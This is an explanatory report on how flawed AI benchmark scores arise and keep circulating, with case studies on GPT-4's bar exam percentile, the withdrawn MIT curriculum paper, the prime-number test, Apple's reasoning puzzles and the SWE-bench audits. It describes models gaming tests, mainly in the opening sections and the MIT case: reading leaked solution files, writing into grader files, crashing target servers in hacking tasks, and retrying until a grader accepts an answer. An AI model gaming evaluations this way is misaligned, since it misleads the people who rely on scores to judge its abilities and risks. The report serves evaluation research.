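# Why discredited AI evaluation results keep circulating after being challenged

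## What a benchmark score is and how it comes to be discredited

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Benchmark scores, usually percentages, are among the most common public evidence of what a model can do. Developers publish them in launch announcements, websites rank models by them, and some companies consider them when judging how dangerous a new model might be. Some scores later turn out to be wrong because the model had been trained on the test questions, the scoring program had a bug, or someone found a way to raise the score without improving the model. The old score can keep appearing in papers, rankings and risk assessments even after critics have publicly explained the error and the publisher of the score has agreed with them. This happens partly because of how scores are produced and how widely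 they spread.

### How a score is made

The benchmark GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult science questions, each with four possible answers. To test a model on it, an evaluator needs a harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and collects its answers. A grader then marks each answer as correct or incorrect. The grader can be a few lines of code that look for a letter, a suite of software tests, a second AI model or a person. The published score is the share of answers marked correct.

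Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write this procedure as a formula:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

From the inside out, D is the set of tasks, P turns them into prompts, I runs the model m on those prompts, E extracts an answer from each reply and grades it, and A combines the grades into the score S. Changing any of D, P, I, E or A can change S even if the model stays the same.

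How much the test setup changes a score varies a great deal. For *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, ran one model on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and sampling settings. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, no more than the chance variation the researchers would expect from so short a test. Harnesses matter much more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. On one coding benchmark, changing only the harness shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

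Grading rules can affect a score just as much. In its own GPQA Diamond runs, Epoch AI gives no credit for a reply that departs from the required answer format. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% under that rule, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Scores also depend on how repeated attempts are combined. If a model solves a task in one of five attempts, it scores 20% under the mean, zero under a majority vote, and 100% if any successful attempt counts as a solution. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks outside testers to state which rule they used, because the rule affects what the test measures.

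Most of this detail is missing from published results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 5,079 reported results for 401 models on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and 98% of the results lacked at least one of the basic facts needed to repeat the test. These details can change a score substantially. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) note in *Every Eval Ever* that LLaMA 65B has two published scores on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, and that the gap came from the harness. Common standards are still new. In early 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was still inviting comments on a first draft of testing guidance, and CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

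### How far one score travels

Suppose a developer tests a new model, Heron, on Lockpick, an imaginary benchmark of 200 hacking puzzles. Heron solves 124 of them, or 62%. In March the developer publishes the score in a launch post and in Heron's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and risk assessment at release. The score may affect that risk assessment. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), for example, describes the ability to complete software tasks as a key component of one of the company's risk levels.

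Next, the 62% is picked up by a score tracker, a website that collects scores published by others and ranks models by them. Epoch AI's hub does this for many benchmarks alongside its own tests. It links to each source and provides a file that anyone can download. A research team then downloads such a file and builds a study on it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) is based on a table of this kind, with 84 models, 133 benchmarks and roughly 2,600 scores from public sources.

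Then a rival developer needs a score for Heron in the comparison table of its own model report, and copies one. This is common practice. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 reports on open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, while only 8 reran the competing models under one setup. Language models classified the reports for that study and no human has checked their work, though a script confirmed that every quotation exists. A copied score can also vary with its source. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report that gives a source for every borrowed figure, notes that the model GPT-OSS-120B scores 58.29 on one test in an NVIDIA report and 45.34 on the test owner's leaderboard.

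A newspaper reports that AI can now solve six in ten hacking puzzles. In April, a policy institute cites the newspaper as evidence that AI systems can do most of a junior hacker's work. The result now appears in seven documents controlled by six publishers.

In June an outsider reads the test transcripts and discovers that in 30 of its 124 successes, Heron had opened a file of solutions left in the test environment. Without those successes the score is 94 out of 200, or 47%. The developer amends its system card and launch post the same day. The tracker's page changes if somebody there looks at the system card again. The research team's downloaded file, the rival's table and the newspaper's archive stay the same. The policy paper is the hardest to find, because it contains neither the word "Lockpick" nor the figure 62%, so a search for either would miss it.

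### Contaminated, miscomputed and gamed scores

Heron's score was contaminated. Contamination occurs when a model is exposed to test questions or answers during training or testing. In a simpler case, Heron would have trained on a blog post with the solutions to forty Lockpick puzzles. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five routes. The training data may contain the test items themselves, the documents used to write them, news of an outcome the model is supposed to predict, or so many similar problems that the pattern gives the answer away. In the fifth route, the exposure happens during the test session, as with Heron's file. Keeping the test set private prevents only the first kind of contamination.

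The clearest evidence comes from models that recite the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models (models not yet tuned for conversation) a few solved examples and a question, then let them keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other items from the same tests word for word, including 96% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval with their reference solutions. When the researchers marked every recited item as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four to last. The lower score is deliberately harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items without having memorized them.

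A miscomputed score results from a mistake in the harness, the grader or the arithmetic. For example, Lockpick's answer key has "443", Heron replies "port 443", and the grader marks it wrong. Berriche and colleagues found a cybersecurity benchmark whose harness cut off every reply at the first line break. One model, Qwen3.6, starts a new line while it is still reasoning, so the grader received blanks. Fixing this and giving the model room to finish raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Such errors can make a model look far weaker than it is, which matters as much as an inflated score when people are judging how dangerous the model is.

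Gaming a benchmark means raising a score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. Heron would be gaming Lockpick if it wrote "solved" into the file that the grader checks. Developers can also game a benchmark by tuning a model to the peculiarities of one test without training on its items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" and looks for it by slightly altering familiar tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on 89 coding tasks fell from 83.8% to 68.0% after such changes. The drop suggests benchmaxxing, though the altered tasks may simply be harder.

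Contamination and gaming often occur together when agents take tests. Angulo and colleagues distinguish them by asking whether the shortcut changed what the model knew about the answer, which is contamination, or what the grader did with an answer already fixed, which is gaming. The distinction matters because isolating the test environment fixes contamination, while redesigning the grader fixes gaming. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, searched the centre's old transcripts for both. In at least 4.8% of the logs from one internal set of hacking tasks, the model succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. On two public benchmarks, they found rates of at least a few tenths of a percent.

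### Four states of a challenged result

A challenge is a public, reasoned claim that a result is wrong or does not mean what people take it to mean. After a challenge, the result can be described in four competing ways, which writers often confuse.

A result is *disputed* when there is a serious reason to doubt it and nobody has settled the matter. Two conflicting measurements are enough. For example, Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, but Epoch AI measured about 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to differences in settings that it could not identify exactly. Suspicions of contamination may never be resolved, because outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's training data. Angulo and colleagues therefore accept "unknown" as a valid entry in their disclosure form. Scientific journals can publish an expression of concern in such situations,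 and JAMS's *Ethical Guidelines for Article Retractions* recommend one when an editor's evidence is inconclusive. According to a summary of publishing guidance by Library Learning Space, it can lead to a retraction, a correction or no action.

A result counts as *shown to be wrong*, rather than disputed, when a critic has found the mistake and demonstrated its effect on the score. The cleanest method is re-grading, which means scoring saved model outputs again with changed grading code or criteria. Since the outputs are the same, any difference in the score comes from the grading. Rerunning the model gives weaker evidence about the old score, because the new outputs may differ by chance or because of something else that has changed since. A model that recites a test item has certainly seen it, but that alone doesn't prove the score wrong, because a critic still has to show how many points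 the exposure added.

*Formally withdrawn* describes the publication record, and the evidence for it is a notice from whoever controls the publication, such as a retraction or a withdrawal. Many wrong numbers never receive a notice, and a notice does not always mean that the number was wrong. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, also recommends retraction when nobody can verify who wrote an article, as Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports. Batzner and colleagues' shared database of evaluation results reflects these differences, with separate flags for disputed, superseded and retracted records. Its maintainers delete none of these records and decline to rule on which of two methodologically valid runs is "correct". When they described the system in June 2026, no one had yet brought them a dispute.

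In the remaining state, a score is *accurate but no longer informative*, typically because the benchmark has become too easy. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed on the test. A study of 60 widely used benchmarks, summarised in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), found high or very high saturation in 29. The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the loss of information with a deliberately simple model. In this model, a score of 50% on one very hard mathematics test places an AI model on a general capability scale to within about 0.75 points, whereas a score of 95% places it only to within about 4.

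A benchmark is retired when its maker or a main user publicly advises others to stop relying on it, as OpenAI did with the coding test SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Retirement applies to the whole benchmark and does not determine which of the four descriptions fits any particular score on it.

### When a discredited result persists

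A result persists when someone uses it as evidence after it has been challenged, without mentioning the challenge. For example, Heron's 62% persists if a second policy paper cites it in July to argue that AI can automate attacks and leaves out the solutions file. The paper from April is out of date but doesn't count, because it appeared before the challenge. A ranking that still displays 62% in July does count, since visitors read it as current.

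Historical and critical citations do not meet the second condition. A history of hacking benchmarks may correctly record that the developer announced 62% in March, and an article on test security may print the same number to explain how solutions leak. Neither claims that Heron can solve 62% of the puzzles, and counting them would group people who spread the correction with those who ignore it.

The test does not require the challenge to be right, because critics, including auditors, also make mistakes. Berriche and colleagues used disagreement among AI models to flag 1,140 benchmark questions whose official answers looked doubtful. An automated checker with access to search examined 998 of them, confirming 238 (23.8%) as errors and dismissing 653 (65.4%) as false alarms. When Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs, most agreed closely, so scores should not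 be presumed suspect either. The third condition therefore concerns only whether an author mentions the challenge. An author who cites a disputed score, notes the objection and explains why it fails has done nothing wrong. Failing to mention an open dispute is also a lesser fault than failing to mention a demonstrated error, and any count of persistent results has to separate the two.

Several kinds of evidence can help show how often discredited results persist and why. Case histories can show that a result kept circulating after it was rebutted, and sometimes who knew, though famous cases are poor evidence of frequency. Audits by outsiders who recompute many published scores can show how many are wrong and by how much. Citation records show how often later authors use a refuted result and whether they mention the refutation, but rarely what those authors had read. Experiments can isolate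 the effect of a correction on the people who see it, though usually in artificial conditions. Formal mathematical models of how claims spread can show which assumptions are enough to keep a false claim circulating, but other evidence is needed to test whether those assumptions hold among AI researchers. The written policies and revision logs of journals, laboratories and score trackers show who has the power to change a published number and whether they used it.

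## Headline claims that outlived their rebuttals

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Within ten weeks, a critic pointed out that the comparison group was mostly people retaking the exam after failing it. Papers and websites were still repeating the figure in 2026. Three other headline claims, two from 2023 and one from 2025, drew equally public objections. One ended in a withdrawal, one in a revision, and one in an argument that neither side clearly won. Newer models have since overtaken all the models involved, so this section focuses on what happened to the claims.

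### GPT-4's "90th percentile" on the bar exam

Many US states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which is marked out of 400. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two longer drafting tasks. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 all three parts. It answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, worth 157 points, compared with an average of 68% for human test takers. For the written half, the researchers gave the model one subquestion at a time. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded its answers by comparing them with sample answers released by state bars. The grades averaged 4.2 out of 6, worth 140 points. GPT-4's total was 297 (OpenAI's figure was 298), above the 260 to 273 that states using the exam require to pass.

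A total of 297 doesn't show how many people scored lower. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the bar exam, publishes no percentiles, so anyone who wants one has to estimate it from other sources. The March 2023 draft of the Katz paper gave a percentile only in a footnote, which cited an unnamed chart "from a recent exam administration" and placed GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile. OpenAI included the figure in the opening paragraph of its GPT-4 research page and in its technical report, where it described its percentile estimates as conservative.

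The number was already changing as it spread that spring. Illinois Tech, one co-author's university, reported in a press release, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, that GPT-4 "scored a 75 percent on the bar exam", enough for the 90th percentile. That combines the accuracy on the multiple-choice half with the rank for the whole exam. A nearly identical release from Germany's Bucerius Law School, *OpenAI and Bucerius Center Collaborate on GPT-4 Evaluation Paper*, put GPT-4 in the top 15% instead. That summer, Oranje's *AI and the Bar Exam*, published in the NCBE's own magazine, applied the 90th percentile to the multiple-choice part alone.

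#### The February test takers

Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to find out where GPT-4's bar exam percentile came from. OpenAI's technical report explains how the company computed percentiles for other exams, but Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no method or source for this one. The best match was a chart from Illinois, which used to publish percentiles for its own, similar exam. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

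Law graduates usually take the exam in July, and many of those who take it in February have failed it before. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. Repeaters do much worse than first-timers. In February 2023, 35% of repeaters in the state passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. The median score on the Illinois charts, converted to the Uniform Bar Exam's scale, was about 264 in February and 282 in July. The same 298 points therefore rank much higher against the February group than on the July chart, where they are at about the 68th percentile.

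Even July flatters the model a little, because about 23% of July candidates nationally are retaking the exam. No chart covers first-timers alone, so Martínez estimated their scores with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. This needs only a mean and a standard deviation. First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, according to the NCBE, and the examiners scale the written half to match, so the mean total is 287.6. For the standard deviation Martínez used New York's passing score and pass rate in the formula

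σ = (x − μ) / z

where x is the passing score, μ is the mean, and z is the number of standard deviations from the mean that corresponds to the share of candidates who failed. The resulting curve puts GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile of first-time takers.

To compare the model with people who qualify as lawyers, Martínez then removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common passing score. About 31% of first-time test takers score below 270 and 62% score below GPT-4, so among those who pass, the share below GPT-4 is (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45%. That figure appears in the paper's results section and table, but the abstract gives the 48th percentile, which the table lists for a round 300 points.

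| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

These figures are also estimates, because the Illinois exam was similar but not identical to the Uniform Bar Exam, and the last two rows depend on the bell curve and on a spread inferred from one state's pass rate. Modest errors in those assumptions would move the 62nd percentile estimate by a few points but would not raise it to the 90th, since a first-time taker needs more than 330 points to reach the 90th percentile on Martínez's curve.

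The right comparison group depends on the question. In *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, a report for the New York State Bar Association (Alexander, 2024), Martínez recommends first-time takers as the general comparison, and those who pass if the percentile is supposed to show how the model compares with an actual lawyer. He also gives candidates' motivation as a reason to distrust every comparison. They gain almost nothing from a score above the pass mark, so few of them train for one, just as a recruit who has to run a seven-minute mile has little reason to train for a six-minute one.

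#### The score behind the percentile

Everything above takes the 298-point score as given. Martínez reran the multiple-choice half 50 times and got 75.6%, compared with the original team's 75.7%. Prompting affected the score more than chance did. A bare instruction to answer the question produced 70.9%, while a prompt with worked examples produced 79.5%, which would be at the 87th percentile of first-time test-takers on that half. So the original test did not overstate the model's multiple-choice ability, and may have understated it.

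The score on the written half is less secure. Official graders work from a detailed rubric, train for the job and practise on 30 shared essays until their marks agree. Martínez notes that the Katz team reported no rubric and no training in bar exam grading, and did not at first hide which answers came from the model. The team compared the model's answers with samples from candidates who had passed, but nobody outside the state board knows what marks those samples received. The Katz team acknowledges that it could not replicate official grading, and reports that outside lawyers who saw selected answers gave marks as high or higher. The exam questions may also have been in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI checked and reported no overlap, but *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a paper on training smaller models for the exam, points out that outsiders cannot verify this.

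These objections challenge GPT-4's ranking but do not overturn its pass. GPT-4 scored 28 points above the usual threshold, and Martínez concedes that the essay marks would have to be wildly inaccurate to reverse that result. Much of the later confusion comes from people treating the pass and the ranking as one claim.

#### The replies

Martínez posted the first version on 18 May 2023. Two weeks later Katz and Bommarito told a reporter that they stood by the 90th percentile. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they considered it conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have set later students back. Neither reason addresses Martínez's objection, which was about who sits the exam in February. The pandemic argument would justify a more recent cohort, but not a cohort of repeaters. Martínez's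 estimate for first-timers already drew on a mean that the NCBE published in 2022.

The two researchers also promised to "correct points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version of their paper, which appeared in April 2024. Its main text reports the 297 points and the pass but gives no percentile for the whole exam, so nothing there supports "top 10%". The reference list includes Martínez's critique.

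A reader who starts from OpenAI's launch material will find the bar exam claim there, and the company has defended it only by citing that material. Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* reported in April 2024 that OpenAI declined to comment when the critique appeared in a journal. When Live Science asked about the claim for *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, a spokesperson referred the magazine to a page in the technical report's appendix. The relevant line names the outside groups that ran the exam but doesn't explain how anyone converted the score into a percentile.

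#### Uses in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, a paper about using chatbots to inform climate policy, listed "scoring the in the top 10% on bar exams" among GPT-4's considerable accomplishments. The passage cites OpenAI's report and has no caveat about the comparison group. The bar exam is unrelated to the paper's subject. The authors used the score as a quick indication that the model was capable before they discussed how often it makes things up.

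*Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (Culleton and Chang, June 2026), a study of engineering problems, is more careful. It attributes the 90th percentile figure to OpenAI and adds that legal scholars urge caution, because the exam is closed-book for people but in effect open-book for a model trained on legal texts, and because it tests little of what lawyers do. These points are fair, and Martínez makes versions of them too. But they concern what the ranking means, so a reader would still conclude that GPT-4 outscored nine in ten candidates. The figure therefore persists by the definition used here, even though Culleton and Chang plainly did not take it at face value.

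The score tracker LLM Stats' *Uniform Bar Exam* leaderboard, last updated in June 2026, lists only GPT-4, with a score of 0.900 out of 1 that it labels self-reported. It links to the Katz paper, which reports 297 out of 400, or 0.74. The 0.900 looks like the 90th percentile entered as a score. A score of 0.900 would mean 360 points, which is at the 98th percentile of first-time takers in Martínez's table. The page does not mention the critique.

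A fourth example, Attorney AI Tools' *Can ChatGPT Pass the Bar Exam?* (2026), repeats the challenged figure despite acknowledging the challenge. The anonymous, advertising-supported blog post describes the critique and gives the 68th percentile, though it attaches that figure to the multiple-choice half. Its later advice to practising lawyers explains what "a 90th-percentile bar exam score" shows about a model's legal knowledge, without referring back to the critique. The post would not count as persistence in a tally because it mentions the challenge, but someone who reads only the advice will still come away with the old number.

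Two other papers did pass the correction on. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, from April 2025, explains the problem with February candidates and reproduces Martínez's corrected percentiles. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, a November 2025 study of AI systems taking a Polish legal exam, reports that re-evaluations put GPT-4 nearer the 40th to 60th percentile. Both papers are about legal exams, while the two that repeated the figure without the challenge are about climate policy and engineering. Four papers are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference is what one would expect if corrections circulate mainly among specialists while the headline number spreads beyond them.

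The correction also lost accuracy as it spread. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* attributes the lower ranking to the scoring rubric and scaling method, and suggests the pass itself was in doubt. Live Science reported the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on essays as rankings among first-time takers, but Martínez had estimated them among people who passed. Tech Brew described 297 as the multiple-choice score, although that half of the exam is worth only 200 points.

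One reporting error probably began in Martínez's critique. He wrote that nine fewer points on the essays would lower GPT-4's "estimated relative performance" to the 24th percentile of first-timers. That can only be the percentile for the written half, since his table puts a total score of 290 at the 53rd. Live Science read it as the percentile for the whole exam. The corrected result is harder to repeat accurately than "top 10%" because it consists of several numbers, each of which needs its comparison group.

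### GPT-4 and the MIT curriculum

In June 2023 Zhang, Drori and colleagues posted a preprint, *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*. They collected 4,550 questions from the problem sets and exams of the courses required for MIT degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They reported that GPT-4, with suitable prompting, solved 100% of a test set that excluded image-based questions.

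GPT-4 first attempted each question without help, then graded its own answer against the official solution. If it marked the answer wrong, it tried the question again with a different technique, such as being shown similar solved questions or being asked to criticise its own answer.

Three MIT students, Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, examined the code and the published part of the data within days, and described what they found in *No, GPT4 can't ace MIT*. Roughly 4% of the test questions could not be solved because they referred to missing diagrams or to earlier parts of a problem, which alone made a perfect score implausible. Some of the "similar" solved questions were near-copies of the question being asked, with the answer included. The system also kept trying until the grader, which had the right answer, accepted its response, so information about the answer leaked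 into the result. On a multiple-choice question, a model that can try again after every wrong answer will eventually be right. In the terms used earlier, the unsolvable questions and the self-grading made the score miscomputed, and the near-copies made it contaminated.

Three of the paper's MIT faculty co-authors, Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, stated publicly that Iddo Drori had posted it without the consent of many of his co-authors and after hearing about problems that needed correcting. They added that GPT-4 could not earn an MIT degree. The paper was withdrawn within weeks, but the notice on the preprint server gives a different reason, that the authors had not received permission to release the data. A reader who finds only the notice will not learn of any problem with the 100% figure.

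### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A month later, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In one test, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made its model far worse.

The test of whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers used 500 numbers, all of them prime. A model that answers "yes" to everything scores 100% on such a test, and one that answers "no" to everything scores zero, although neither can tell a prime from any other number. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), after trying the March and June versions on 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed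 "not prime". The apparent collapse in ability was a change in the model's default answer.

The authors revised the paper and added non-primes to balance the test. The March version then scored 84% and the June version 51%, which reduced the drop from 95 points to 33. The June figure is what a model would get by always giving the same answer, as the critics had said. The March figure fits their account less well, because a model that always answered "prime" would also have scored about 50%. The critics were right about the test but probably went too far in concluding that the March model could not identify primes. The revised results still supported the paper's broader point that a model's behaviour can change substantially between versions under the same name.

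This correction was the most straightforward of the four because the authors controlled the paper, the fault was easy to explain, and fixing it required one more set of questions.

### Apple and "The Illusion of Thinking"

The challenge to *The Illusion of Thinking* was itself partly wrong. The paper, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) on four puzzles that can be made steadily harder. Ordinary models did as well or better on easy versions. Reasoning models did better on medium versions, and both kinds failed completely beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had room to write more. Many readers took this as evidence that the models did not really reason.

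The dispute centred on two of the puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks between pegs, one disk at a time, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

Alex Lawsen replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short paper that listed an AI model, Claude Opus, as first author. It made three objections. The longest Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limit. The River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution with the three-person boat used in the test, so the grader was marking models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. And models did well on Hanoi when asked to write a short program that solves the puzzle instead of listing every move. Lawsen later described the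 reply as a joke that had got out of hand and acknowledged that it contained mistakes, but by then many people were citing it as a refutation.

The River Crossing objection is correct, and those results cannot show a limit on reasoning. But it doesn't cover the failure the Apple paper also reported with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes only 11 moves. The argument about output length is weaker. At roughly ten tokens (word fragments) per move, ten disks need about 10,000 tokens, and the Apple team allowed up to 64,000. Accuracy had already reached zero by about ten disks, so lack of space explains the failures on the very largest puzzles but not where the failures began.

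Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, a Spanish group, reran the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models still had trouble with Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work through it in stages, but they could handle solvable River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs. The evidence still supports a narrower finding, that the reasoning models of early 2025 became unreliable at carrying out long sequences of exact steps, even when the procedure was simple. It does not support the general collapse across puzzles as first reported, and it never settled whether the models "really" reason.

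Citing the Apple paper without the objection leaves out a demonstrated error in one puzzle, but citing Lawsen's reply as conclusive is also one-sided.

### Claims that left no trace

The bar exam claim is included here because people kept repeating it, so it can't be used to estimate how often rebutted claims persist. Suppose critics rebut 200 headline scores in a year and 190 of them quietly fall out of use. Someone looking for examples of persistence would find the other ten and could write a convincing history of each without learning that 95% of the corrections had worked. Corrections do sometimes work, at least at the source: the MIT paper was gone within weeks, and the prime-number paper had new numbers.

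The search for later uses has the same bias. A search for "90th percentile" finds only papers that print the phrase, so it misses authors who heeded Martínez's correction by leaving out the bar exam altogether.

Four cases cannot show why any one claim lasted. The bar exam figure was short and easy to remember, it came from a famous company, its publisher never changed it, and the exact correction was awkward to state. Any of these might have been enough. The MIT paper differed on nearly all of them, so comparing the two cases cannot show which factor mattered. To estimate how often challenged results persist, researchers would need to start with a list chosen without regard to whether the results kept circulating, then follow all of them, including the ones that disappeared.

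## Faulty benchmarks that laboratories still report

Each claim in the previous section depended on one set of results, which its authors could withdraw, recompute or leave alone. A fault in a benchmark affects every score on that benchmark, including scores for models built after critics found the fault, so it is harder to contain. SWE-bench, a family of tests in which a model repairs real software, is a well-documented example. In February 2026 OpenAI advised other developers to stop reporting one version, SWE-bench Verified, and to use another, SWE-bench Pro. In July it withdrew its recommendation of Pro because Pro was faulty too. Developers went on reporting both, and some of the new scores are higher than a model could reach by solving only the tasks that auditors considered fair.

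### How a bug report becomes a test

Programmers develop much of the world's open-source software in public on GitHub, a website that hosts code. Someone who finds a bug posts a description of it, called an issue. A programmer then submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to fix the bug, often with new tests, which are short programs that check that the repaired code behaves correctly.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, built its tasks from resolved issues in 12 Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It doesn't see the programmer's fix, known as the gold patch, or the tests that came with it. Those hidden tests are used to grade the model's code. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others passed before the fix and should still pass, which shows that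 the model hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its code passes all of them.

This method can reject correct fixes because the programmer wrote the tests to check one particular fix. Suppose an issue asks for a function that reads dates but doesn't specify a name, and the programmer calls it "parse_day". If the hidden tests call the function by that name, a model that writes a correct function called "read_date" will fail. Some tests also check so little that a half-finished fix passes.

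In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove faulty tasks from the SWE-bench coding benchmark. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Laboratories soon routinely included their scores on it in launch announcements.

### The February audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. A second team rechecked every fault they reported.

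On 23 February OpenAI announced that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, for a person as well as for a model. In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and required details that the issue never mentioned. One task, from a tool called Pylint, is to add support for a Python feature. Its tests import a function named "get_annotation", so a working solution without a function of that name crashes before the tests begin. In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for work nobody had asked for. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the original pull request fixed three, and the tests cover all of them. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

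The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which o3 did not solve consistently, so it does not mean that most of the benchmark is broken. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and this is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. Since o3 passed those consistently, few of them are likely to have tests that reject correct solutions, but they could still have tests that accept incorrect ones, which an audit of failures would not find.

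OpenAI also looked for contamination after noticing that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, from the web framework Django, the tests require a setting called "edit_only" that the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced the setting around version 4.1. If all 31 tasks are among the 82 that the engineers had judged almost impossible, the model passed 38% of those 82.

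To test whether other models had also memorized the tasks, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach between turns. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's prompts had not given away the solution. All three models reproduced a gold patch or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Given little more than a task's identification number, Gemini produced the key change and the lines where it belonged. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word.

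These examples don't show how much exposure raised the models' scores, because OpenAI published neither the number of tasks each model remembered nor a score that excluded them. It also reported evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen, but didn't say how much better. The finding about faulty tests is stronger because OpenAI gave a count and described its method. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified and asked other developers to do the same.

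### The replacement and its audit

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro until better tests were available. Pro was built in a similar way, from the history of public and private software projects, but its tasks are longer and more realistic. OpenAI had run the same memory probe on Pro and found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch from memory. It did not report a comparable review of Pro's tests, although faulty tests were half of its case against Verified.

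The next day, an outside critic who had used Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks agreed online that Verified had problems but warned that Pro was much worse. Many of its tests barely checked the feature in question. For example, one task asks the model to let people register for a forum with an invitation and no email address, yet the tests supply an email address every time. In another task, a correct "is not one of" check fails the hidden tests because they date from before anybody noticed that the original check behaved exactly like "is one of". The critic suspected that Pro's creators had collected any code change that touched a test file, whether or not the new tests were meaningful. Another person later audited the full set, estimated that between 15% and 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, and reported this to the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply.

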